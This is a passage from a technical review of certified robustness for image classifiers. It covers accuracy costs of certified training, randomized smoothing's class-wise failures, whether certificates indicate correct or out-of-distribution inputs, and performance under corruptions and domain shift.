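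In their experiments, an ordinary network classified 93.81% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none of them under attack at radius 0.031. An adversarially trained network had 83.51% standard accuracy and 43.51% accuracy under the same attack. On its training images, that network scored 99.84% without an attack and about 93% with one, so it was nearly both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but much less so on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, helped somewhat. On SVHN, it raised the adversarially trained network's standard accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and its accuracy under attack from 54.17% to 57.90%. An ordinary network without dropout still had a higher standard accuracy, at 95.85%.

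Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent to robustness. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence for these datasets, but nobody has yet confirmed it by training a CIFAR-10 network that is robust at that radius without losing accuracy.

### The cost in current certified training

Three papers from 2026 show how much accuracy networks currently lose when trained for ℓ∞ certification. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes CC-Dist, which trains a network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher while using interval bounds to keep the network certifiable. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes AD-CERT, which trains the network to imitate the teacher's output probabilities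 instead. Kaulen and colleagues used automated searches to find better settings for older methods, including SABR and MTL-IBP.

In the table, each cell gives standard accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (Yang and colleagues) | 93.8 / – | 93.8 / 0 | – |
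| Adversarially trained teacher (De Palma) | 88.2 / 1.2 | 78.2 / 0.0 | 47.2 / 17.4 |
| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SABR, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 82.0 / 64.1 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| SortNet, a Lipschitz network (Melis and colleagues) | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

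The undefended network's certified accuracy at 8/255 must be zero, because the attack succeeded on every image. For TinyImageNet, the nearest comparison is the adversarially trained teacher. The teachers' certified accuracies come from only the first 500 test images. On TinyImageNet, those images seem to be easier than the rest, and CC-Dist certified 32.6% of them.

At 8/255, standard accuracy falls by about 16 points from the undefended network to the adversarially trained teacher, and by another 23 points from the teacher to CC-Dist. The first figure is rough because the two networks differ in design, but the teacher and CC-Dist share an architecture. More than half of the loss thus comes from making robustness provable. Against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, CC-Dist classified 36.8% of images correctly, fewer than the teacher's 41.6%. Its advantage is a proof of robustness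 for about 35% of the images, which the teacher lacks.

On MNIST, robustness comes with almost no loss of accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, AD-CERT has 99.25% standard accuracy and 98.53% certified accuracy, while its teacher has 99.47% standard accuracy. So for at least one dataset with well-separated classes, engineers have trained a network that is both highly accurate and certifiably robust at this radius.

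Evidence also suggests that part of the accuracy loss on harder datasets is avoidable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding the teacher raised De Palma's average standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. Better settings alone can produce larger gains. SABR reached 30.6% standard and 21.0% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet in a 2025 benchmark, and Kaulen and colleagues' search raised these to 42.1% and 27.4%. However, a trade-off remains even when a method is well tuned. Another of their SABR networks has higher certified accuracy, at 28.9%, but lower standard accuracy, at 40.6%.

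Progress at 8/255 has largely stalled. Kaulen and colleagues retuned plain interval bound propagation, the oldest method of this type, and got 52.6% standard and 35.1% certified accuracy, close to the newest results. They also warn that published scores are too high because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test set. Kaulen's group did the same for the figures in the table, to allow comparison, but when they chose settings on separate images, the results were almost always worse.

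### Loose bounds and restricted architectures

Interval bounds are usually too wide, so training on them penalises a network for outputs that no input in the ball produces. The network can reduce this penalty by becoming less sensitive to its input, but then it also responds less to the differences that separate classes.

Most recent methods limit the damage by mixing two measures of error:

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss.

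The adversarial loss is the error on the worst input that an attack finds, so it may understate the true worst case, while the interval loss overstates it. This weighted sum is the MTL-IBP method, for which De Palma used α = 0.004 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. The larger radius requires far more weight on the loose bounds, which helps to explain why accuracy falls so much more there. SABR instead computes intervals only for a smaller box inside the ball, placed around an input that an attack has found.

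When Melis and colleagues lowered α on TinyImageNet, putting less weight on interval bounds, standard accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. Too much weight on interval bounds can therefore reduce both standard and certified accuracy.

Networks trained on tighter bounds have consistently done worse than those trained on looser ones, even though tighter bounds seem like the obvious remedy. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter bounds making the loss change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes the loss harder to reduce in training.

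Architecture also affects accuracy. Most of the certified networks in the table have seven layers, although larger networks are often better at ordinary classification. De Palma tried an 18-layer ResNet as an adversarially trained teacher on TinyImageNet, and its standard accuracy was 50.9%, against 47.2% for the seven-layer network. But when he trained a ResNet for certification on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its standard accuracy was 74.0%, against 81.6% for the smaller network.

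Lipschitz networks restrict the architecture more directly by limiting how fast the scores can change, so similar-looking images of different classes cannot both have large margins. Brau and colleagues note that the score often changes more slowly than this limit allows, which makes the certificate smaller than the true distance to the boundary. At 8/255, SortNet, a Lipschitz network, has the highest certified accuracy in the table by more than four points, and De Palma suspects that standard ReLU networks have a fundamental weakness at that radius. At the smaller radii, SortNet is much worse than the others on both measures.

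Lipschitz networks built to resist ℓ2 changes to the input have also lost accuracy. Hu and colleagues list earlier ones with standard accuracies of 72% to 75% on CIFAR-10, about 20 points below the undefended network's 93.8%. Their own network beats these on nearly every measure.

### Noise and shrinking classes

Randomized smoothing works with any architecture, but larger certificates need more noise, which hides details that the classifier needs.

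Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on equally noisy images. As σ rose from 0.12 to 3.00, accuracy fell, while the mean certified radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80. The average certified radius over all images, counting errors as zero, peaked at 0.51 for σ = 0.5 and fell to 0.32 by σ = 3.00.

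Some classes lose much more than others:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% |

Cats fare worst at both the lowest and the highest of these noise levels. A single accuracy figure for the whole test set would not show this.

A class's decision region is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves an input with d values by a distance of about σ√d, which is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image when σ = 0.5. If a class's region is much smaller than that, most noisy copies of an image fall outside it, even when the image is at the region's centre, and a neighbouring class can win the vote.

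Mohapatra and colleagues proved that every bounded decision region shrinks once σ is large enough. If the region fits inside a ball of radius R and there are c classes, it vanishes when σ exceeds R√c/√d. With ten classes and σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 class would disappear if its region fitted inside a ball of radius 8.7. Real decision regions may be unbounded or oddly shaped, so the formula can't predict the accuracy for cats, but a modest amount of noise per pixel can eliminate a class. The neighbouring class takes over the region, and an image there can receive a valid certificate for the wrong class.

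Training on noisy images reduces the problem. Without it, smoothing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5 left more than three-quarters of the classes with 0% accuracy, while one class had 98%. But Mohapatra and colleagues proved that noisy training does not always solve the problem. In their example, one class sits at a single point, and the other is split between a nearby point and a remote one that holds only a small share ε of the data. For certain distances and noise levels, the trained and smoothed classifier's accuracies on the two classes differ by 1 − ε, so it gets almost all of one class wrong. If the points span a range from 0 to 1, this happens at about σ = 0.7, which is within the range that researchers use.

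### Training and test data from the same source

Every accuracy in this section is for inputs from the same source as the training data. The benchmark scores come from each dataset's own test images, and both theorems assume one fixed distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues' task shows why that assumption matters. The classifier that uses only the strong feature has a valid certificate at every input, for any ℓ∞ radius below 1, and is right 95% of the time. If the strong feature matched the label only 60% of the time in a new setting, this classifier's accuracy would fall to 60%, but all its certificates would remain valid. The averaging classifier, which any attacker with ε = 0.06 can defeat, would still be right 99.87% of the time. If the new setting reversed the weak features instead, the certified classifier's accuracy would stay at 95% and the averaging classifier's would fall to 0.13%.

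## Whether a certificate signals a correct answer: a theorem and its tests

A certificate does not depend on the true label, but it could still help indicate whether an answer is right. If wrong answers tend to lie close to a decision boundary, they will be certified less often than right ones, and an operator without labels could put more trust in certified answers. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, using familiar images, altered images and images of no known class. They also proved a theorem about inputs far from the training data.

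### Familiar traffic signs

Franco and colleagues trained four small networks on ten classes from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. Two were fully connected, with 210 and 610 neurons. The other two were convolutional, applying the same small filters across the whole image, and had 4,852 neurons each. One of the convolutional networks was trained adversarially. Standard accuracy on 4,800 test images ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%.

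GPUPoly, a bound-propagation program, then tried to certify each network's own prediction for every test image at 400 ℓ∞ radii. The researchers used the labels only afterwards, to count how many certified answers were right or wrong.

Wrong answers lost their certificates much faster than right ones. In the paper's rounded example, requiring a small certified radius reduces right answers from about 90% to 80% and wrong answers from 8% to 2%. This removes about 11% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, so the share of accepted answers that are right rises from about 92% to 98%. The researchers found similar results with certificates for small rotations and other geometric changes.

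The useful radius was tiny, about 0.003 for the ordinarily trained convolutional network. At that radius, 75% of test images were certified and correct, and 1% were certified and wrong. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.003 is less than one step on the 255-step brightness scale. So a certificate can help separate right answers from wrong ones while offering almost no protection against an attacker.

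In the rounded example, 10 of every 16 rejected answers are right, so most answers without a certificate are still correct. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) explains that this happens because an input close to a boundary may be on either side of it. Cullen and colleagues allow that the heuristic linking small radii to wrong answers might be useful for ranking inputs by risk. It works well on these traffic signs, where the chance of error is about 2% with a certificate and 38% without one.

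Franco and colleagues summarise the results over all radii with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of correct answers certified against the share of wrong answers certified. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 100 means perfect separation, and 50 is no better than chance. The four networks scored between 75.8 and 87.7. The fully connected network with 610 neurons had the lowest score, although it was slightly more accurate than the one with 210. GPUPoly certified fewer of the larger network's answers, so the signal depends on how well the verifier handles the network as well as on the network itself.

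### Larger networks

Yan and Weng (2025) ran the closest later test on familiar data in *RAT*. They attacked each image with changes of different sizes and recorded the smallest one that altered the answer, rather than computing certificates. This method overestimates the distance to the boundary but is fast enough for large networks.

Their results agree with the traffic-sign experiment. In an 18-layer network, the median distance was 0.00089 for correct answers and 0.00017 for wrong ones, with an AUC of 82.9. Adversarial training made the network several times more robust, raising the medians to 0.0033 and 0.0005, but the AUC stayed almost the same at 82.5, so robustness was no better a sign of correctness than before. On a wider network for CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training raised the AUC from 92.6 to 95.5.

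A network's confidence can also signal whether its answer is correct, and it takes much less computation than a certificate because it requires only a single run of the network. The softmax function turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest of these is its confidence. Yan and Weng trained networks to keep correctly classified training images far from the decision boundary and misclassified ones close to it. On CIFAR-10, distance from the boundary then separated correct from incorrect answers better than confidence did, with an AUC of 95.9 against 93.7. On ImageNet, confidence did better, with an AUC of 86.8 against 84.7.

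*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) studies networks that predict an angle and reports that nearly all certified predictions were within 10° of the true value. That figure is hard to interpret without the share of all predictions within 10°, because if nearly all predictions were that accurate, nearly all certified ones would be too, even if certification were unrelated to accuracy.

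### The same networks on altered signs

Franco and colleagues then repeated the experiment after blurring the traffic-sign test images, rotating them by up to 30° either way, or rescaling them by a factor between 0.1 and 1. Each cell below gives standard accuracy in per cent, then the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Test images | Convolutional, ordinary training | Convolutional, adversarial training | Fully connected, 610 neurons | Fully connected, 210 neurons |
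|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.7 / 85.7 | 90.8 / 87.7 | 85.4 / 75.8 | 84.8 / 81.4 |
| Blurred | 91.7 / 79.7 | 85.7 / 82.4 | 80.2 / 69.3 | 77.9 / 66.9 |
| Rotated | 63.8 / 69.0 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 59.7 / 66.5 | 59.0 / 70.4 |
| Rescaled | 38.6 / 50.9 | 38.6 / 54.4 | 24.9 / 49.6 | 27.4 / 53.1 |

Rescaling reduced the ordinarily trained convolutional network's accuracy from 92.7% to 38.6%. It also reduced the AUC from 85.7 to 50.9, which means the network's certificates were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

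This harms the operator in two ways, because fewer answers are right and the certificates are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose certificates still covered 89% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, as in the rounded example. At 38.6% accuracy, a certified answer would then be right about 69% of the time, close to the 67% in the hypothetical table of 1,000 shifted inputs. But an AUC near 50 suggests certificates cover right and wrong answers about equally. In that case, a certified answer would be right only about 39% of the time, the same as any other answer.

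Rescaling by a factor of 0.1 shrinks a sign 32 pixels wide to about three pixels, which no person could read. The milder changes are more informative about ordinary use. Blurring lowered the ordinarily trained convolutional network's accuracy by only one point but its AUC by six. The table supports only a loose relationship between the two measures, although Franco and colleagues conclude that the AUC falls in proportion to accuracy. For example, the smallest network had a lower AUC on blurred signs than on rotated ones, even though it classified far more of the blurred signs correctly.

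Yan and Weng also tested their distance score on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. For every kind, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the competing scores did, so a signal can weaken under shift and still be the best one available.

### Why certificates grow far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses the structure of ReLU networks to prove that their confidence approaches 100% on inputs very far from the training data. Franco and colleagues extended the argument to certificates.

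Each neuron in a ReLU network either passes on its value or outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. It is then an affine function,

f(x) = Vx + a,

where V is a table of weights with one row for each class, and a is a list of constants. Every pattern of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region of the input space, and a network has only finitely many such patterns.

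For an input x, the point αx moves outward along a straight ray as the number α grows. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and later return. Since the number of regions is finite, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves, and from there on V and a stay the same.

Let vₖ be the row of V for class k. In this last region, class k leads class t by

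α(vₖ − vₜ)·x + (aₖ − aₜ).

The first term grows in proportion to α, and the second is constant. If no two rows of V are identical, for almost every direction one class has a larger value of v·x than all the others. Its lead grows without limit as α increases, so its softmax confidence approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting low-confidence answers cannot catch these inputs.

The certified radius grows too. Changing the input by δ changes the lead by (vₖ − vₜ)·δ, which is at most ‖vₖ − vₜ‖ × ‖δ‖ in the ℓ2 norm. No change smaller than

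lead / ‖vₖ − vₜ‖

can therefore put class t ahead. The denominator is fixed, so the radius increases along with the lead.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two classes, and the score for class A exceeds the score for class B by 3x₁ + 4x₂. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5. At (1, 1) the difference in scores is 7, so the certified radius is 7/5 = 1.4. At (100, 100) the difference is 700 and the radius is 140. If all the training data lie near (1, 1), the certified radius is a hundred times larger at a point far from every training example.

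The formula assumes that the whole norm ball lies in the same region as its centre, which Franco and colleagues note is not guaranteed. A long strip of constant width, for instance, cannot hold a ball wider than the strip. But a ray can stay in such a strip only if it runs parallel to the sides, and a negligible share of directions do. Almost every ray ends in a region that widens like a cone, which has room for a growing ball. When Franco and colleagues multiplied one input by factors of up to 10,000, its certified ℓ∞ radius rose in proportion.

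Changing the certification method does not remove the problem. A Lipschitz certificate for such a network divides the lead by a constant, as in Brau and colleagues' formula, so the certificate grows with the lead. In randomized smoothing, the noise becomes small relative to the distance from the boundary, so nearly all the noisy copies get the same class.

Some other classifiers become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that in a radial basis function network, whose scores come from functions that peak at training examples, all scores approach zero far from the data, so the network gives every class about the same probability. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes a modified neural classifier whose confidence also provably falls.

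### Images have limited pixel values

The theorem's main limitation is that it concerns inputs that can grow without bound, which pixel values cannot do. If both values in the two-class example must lie between 0 and 1, the point (100, 100) is excluded, the largest possible lead is 7, at (1, 1), and no input has a radius above 1.4. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the situation their theorem describes is unlikely with normalised images, so the theorem alone cannot explain what happens to a photograph of an unknown object.

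The theorem is more relevant to tables of numbers, such as hospital records. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) showed that, under a mild condition on the weights, the result holds even if only one value becomes extreme, as could happen when a laboratory result is entered in the wrong units. The paper also proved that the usual remedies don't help, because several common measures of uncertainty approach a constant as the value grows, even when they combine the predictions of many networks.

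Hein and colleagues showed by experiment that a network can be highly confident on unfamiliar images even within the pixel limits. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. They then cut all values back to the valid range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values reach the upper limit, so the image is nearly white.

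The same network was also confident on real photographs from other datasets. Its average confidence was 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers from SVHN, and 76% on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in a hundred other classes. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to have low confidence on noise images and everything within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 of them. This network's average confidence was only 26% on the house numbers but still 76% on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look more like the training data.

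These figures measure confidence, and a network can give a very stable answer with low confidence. Certified radii on unfamiliar images therefore have to be measured separately.

### Certified radius as an OOD detector

An engineer could use the certified radius as an OOD detector by rejecting every input whose radius is too small. To test this, Franco and colleagues mixed familiar test images with images that belong to none of the known classes. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

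They compared the radius with four standard detectors, including one that uses the softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Some networks had also been trained with outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images so that the network learns to treat them as unfamiliar. The CIFAR-10 row comes from the paper's supplement.

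| Familiar data and type of training | Unfamiliar images | Certified radius | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ordinary | Letters | 81.9 | 79.3 | 91.4 |
| MNIST digits, ordinary | Clothing | 78.3 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| MNIST digits, outlier exposure | Letters | 82.3 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | House numbers | 65.8 | 75.4 | 89.8 |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 73.8 |
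| Traffic signs, adversarial | House numbers | 70.3 | 83.7 | 89.0 |
| Traffic signs, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 | 18.9 | 97.9 | 97.8 |
| Traffic signs, outlier exposure | House numbers | 34.2 | 97.7 | 97.3 |

For the first network, digits usually have larger radii than letters, and the certified radius is a slightly better detector than the softmax confidence. It is still not a good one, because a threshold that accepts 95% of the digits also accepts 48% of the letters. The Mahalanobis detector does better in every row. It is also much faster, since GPUPoly took about 20 minutes to check 1,000 images at a single radius on the largest network.

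The result for traffic signs with outlier exposure is much worse than chance. An AUC of 18.9 means that a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 picture, such as an aeroplane or a frog, has a larger radius than a randomly chosen traffic sign about 81% of the time. At most radii, the verifier certifies a larger share of the unfamiliar pictures than of the signs. An operator who trusted the inputs with the largest certificates would select the ones the network should reject. Reversing the rule would give an AUC of 81.1 for this network, but the reversed rule would fail for the other networks in the table.

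The softmax detector scores 97.9 on the same network and the same kind of pictures. The two scores can differ so much because confidence depends on how far the top class leads, while the radius also depends on how quickly that lead can shrink. Suppose the top class for a traffic sign leads by 10, and the lead can shrink by up to 1,000 per unit of distance, which gives a radius of 0.01. For a picture of a frog, the top class might lead by only 0.1, but the lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, which gives a radius of 0.05. With two classes, the softmax confidence would be above 99.9% for the sign and about 52% for the frog. The low confidence makes the frog easy to recognise as unfamiliar, even though it has the larger certificate.

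These numbers are invented, but they fit the explanation that Franco and colleagues propose. The researchers suggest that outlier exposure makes the scores change more steadily around unfamiliar pictures but irregularly around traffic signs, so verification fails more often on the signs. They recommend using certificates together with an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

Outlier exposure doesn't always have this effect, since the digit network with the same kind of training scored 82.3. No one appears to have repeated the traffic-sign experiment, which used one modest network and 1,000 images from each dataset. It shows that unfamiliar inputs can have larger certificates than familiar ones, but not how often this happens in larger systems.

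### Distances that do detect unfamiliar inputs

Several detectors rely on the opposite pattern, in which unfamiliar inputs lie closer to decision boundaries. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) measures the distance from an input's features, the values in the network's second-to-last layer, to the decision boundary. The formula for this distance has the same form as the radius above, a lead divided by the length of a weight vector. But the detector averages the distance over all the other classes, then divides the average by the distance between the input's features and the average features of the training data.

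Dividing by the distance from the training average, which an ordinary certificate does not do, keeps a point from scoring higher just because it is far away. In the two-class example, suppose the training average is at the origin. The point (1, 1) has a radius of 1.4 and lies 1.41 from the average, and the point (100, 100) has a radius of 140 and lies 141 from it. The ratio of radius to distance is 0.99 for both. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the method as comparing inputs at equal deviation from the average.

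Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, refined the idea by measuring the distance from an input's features to those of actual training images in the other classes. They averaged the AUC over four unfamiliar datasets:

| Familiar data | Distance score | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.1 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 92.6 | 87.0 |

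These distances are not certificates, because they are measured between a network's features rather than between pixels, and the nearest training image of another class may lie well beyond the boundary. The method also has trouble with unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and tested it on 6 to 9. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar digits, the detector also accepted 44% of the unfamiliar ones.

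*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that a small, deliberately chosen change to the input shifts the softmax confidence more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. This fits the rows of Franco and colleagues' table in which familiar images have larger radii, though a change in confidence doesn't necessarily change the predicted class.

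Formal verification can also produce a more useful signal than the radius. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) uses a verifier to find a set of pixels that, if held fixed, prevents small changes to all the other pixels from altering the network's answer. For networks trained on MNIST, the size of this set was better than softmax confidence at detecting unfamiliar inputs, in this case traffic signs and CIFAR-10 pictures.

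## Experiments with certified models on corrupted images and new settings

Franco and colleagues tested whether certificates help to separate right answers from wrong ones. An operator also needs to know how much of a certified classifier's accuracy and robustness survives when the data change, which two groups tested on images of known classes. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, concluded that certified models are not yet ready for real-world use. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, found that certified robustness carries over to settings the model has never seen.

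### Smoothed classifiers on corrupted photographs

CIFAR-10-C is a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Sun, Mehra and colleagues certified smoothed classifiers on 500 images for every corruption and severity, with σ = 0.25. They compared three ways of training the base classifier. Gaussian training, the method of Cohen and colleagues, adds random noise to the training images. SmoothAdv combines that noise with adversarial training, and MACER combines it with an objective that enlarges the certified radius.

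They sorted the corruptions by spatial frequency, which describes how quickly a pattern varies across the picture. Speckled noise has a high frequency because it changes from one pixel to the next, while fog has a low frequency because it varies slowly over large areas. Most kinds of blur belong to a middle group. The average certified radius (ACR) counts wrong answers as zero, and the table gives its mean over the five severities.

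| Test images | Gaussian | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.539 |
| High-frequency group | 0.435 | 0.479 | 0.501 |
| Middle group | 0.353 | 0.427 | 0.436 |
| Low-frequency group | 0.301 | 0.325 | 0.344 |
| – Brightness | 0.439 | 0.451 | 0.477 |
| – Snow | 0.394 | 0.418 | 0.443 |
| – Frost | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.381 |
| – Fog | 0.187 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| – Contrast | 0.137 | 0.175 | 0.185 |

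High-frequency corruptions lowered ACR by 6% to 8%, and low-frequency ones by 35% to 37%. Among the low-frequency corruptions, fog and contrast changes cut ACR by more than half for all three classifiers, while frost cut it by 25% to 30% and brightness by 5% to 13%.

The corruptions reduced ACR more on ImageNet. A classifier trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 had an ACR of 0.600 on unaltered photographs and an average of 0.256 across the 15 corruptions. In fog, its ACR fell almost to zero, at 0.013.

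### Why fog does more damage than noise

To check that the result was not limited to these 15 corruptions, Sun, Mehra and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad to fine. They scaled every pattern to an ℓ2 length of 4, so differences in ACR could not come from the size of the change. They then added one pattern at a time to each of 200 test images, or subtracted it, and computed the ACR. For all three classifiers, ACR was below 0.3 with broad and medium patterns but stayed high with fine ones.

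They trace this weakness to the noise used in training. In natural pictures, the power of a wave pattern is roughly proportional to 1/f², where f is its frequency, so a pattern ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power. Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency. Noise that adds 1% to the power of a broad pattern therefore doubles the power of one ten times finer. A network trained on noisy pictures learns to tolerate changes in fine patterns, but the noise leaves broad patterns almost intact.

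Fog and contrast changes probably do further damage by making the picture fainter. Suppose a corruption reduces contrast to 30% by moving every pixel towards the picture's average, and smoothing then adds noise with σ = 0.25. The result is the same as adding noise with σ = 0.25/0.3 ≈ 0.83 to the original picture and then reducing the contrast of the noisy result. Relative to the picture, the noise is therefore more than three times as strong as usual.

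Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that the low-frequency corruptions are not simply too hard, because networks trained for robustness without certificates remain accurate on them. But those networks don't add noise to the images they classify, so the certified models may also be failing because their added noise obscures low-contrast images. The Fourier test separately supports the frequency explanation, since adding a wave pattern doesn't lower the contrast of the original picture.

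### Training on more varied frequencies

If the training noise is the cause, more varied training images should help. Sun, Mehra and colleagues developed FourierMix, which splits each training image into wave patterns, randomly strengthens or weakens every pattern by a similar proportion, shifts the patterns slightly, and reassembles the image. It then blends this image with rotated or otherwise displaced copies. They combined FourierMix with a consistency penalty, which discourages the network from giving different outputs for different versions of the same image.

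| Training | Unaltered | High frequency | Middle | Low frequency | Mean of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.363 |
| Noise and a standard consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 | 0.439 |
| The same, with FourierMix | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.444 |
| FourierMix and an extended penalty | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 | 0.460 |

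The full method raised the mean ACR by 27%, from 0.363 to 0.460, but the standard penalty alone achieved most of that gain. The second and third rows use the same penalty and differ only in FourierMix, which raised ACR on low-frequency corruptions from 0.346 to 0.375 but lowered it on high-frequency ones from 0.520 to 0.504. This trade-off would be expected if the proposed cause is correct.

The full method still has this weakness. Its ACR was 0.275 in fog and 0.220 with altered contrast, 49% and 59% below the same network's ACR on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the mean ACR over the corruptions was 0.395 with the standard penalty alone and 0.397 with the full method.

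Adapting the classifier to unlabelled images from the new data did not help either. Sun, Mehra and colleagues used 500 corrupted images to update the statistics the network uses to rescale its internal values. Mean ACR fell slightly, from 0.363 to 0.356, or to 0.357 with a more elaborate version. They attribute this to the small number of images.

### Unseen styles and an unseen hospital

Alhamoud and colleagues studied changes of setting. Their main dataset for certification, PACS, shows the same object classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained smoothed classifiers on three styles, tested them on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four choices of unseen style. The ACR for changes to pixel values was only about 6% lower on the unseen style than on the familiar ones.

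They explain this by showing that tolerance of noise carries over between styles. On images with noise of standard deviation 0.25, a network trained without noise classified 60.3% correctly in familiar styles and 52.7% in the unseen one. Training on noisy images from only the familiar styles raised these figures to 91.4% and 75.1%.

The visual difference between the unseen style and the training styles did not predict how much the ACR fell. By a standard measure of visual difference between image collections, photographs were the least like the other three styles. Yet when photographs were the unseen style, the ACR for small shifts of position was higher on them than on the training styles. The adversarially trained networks in the same paper started from weights learned on ImageNet photographs. If the smoothed networks did too, they had already learned from photographs before being trained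 on the other styles.

CAMELYON17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to decide whether an image contains a tumour. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on images from four hospitals and tested on images from the fifth. For changes to pixel values, certified accuracy dropped about four times as much as on PACS.

Standard accuracy showed the opposite pattern. For networks without robust training, it fell from 94.7% to 80.2% on the unseen PACS style but only from 97.5% to 93.6% at the unseen hospital. The comparison is indirect because these networks were not the smoothed classifiers. Still, anyone predicting the loss of certified accuracy from the loss of standard accuracy would have expected a smaller loss at the hospital.

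### Two ways for the average radius to fall

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, point out that a shift can lower ACR in two ways. The classifier may give a wrong answer, which counts as a radius of zero, or it may give a right answer with less of a majority among the noisy copies, which reduces the radius. When wrong answers count as zero,

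ACR = standard accuracy × mean radius of the correct answers.

Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy on ten familiar images and certifies each correct answer at a radius of 0.5. The table shows three possible shifts, again with the same radius for every correct answer.

| Test images | Standard accuracy | Mean radius of correct answers | ACR | Certified accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 0.50 | 0.4 | 80% |
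| Shift with more wrong answers | 40% | 0.50 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Shift with smaller radii | 80% | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Shift with more wrong answers and larger radii | 40% | 1.00 | 0.4 | 40% |

The first two shifts both halve ACR, but they call for different responses. More wrong answers make the system fail even if nobody attacks it, while smaller radii leave its answers as good as before and matter only if someone or something alters the inputs. The last shift halves the classifier's accuracy without changing ACR.

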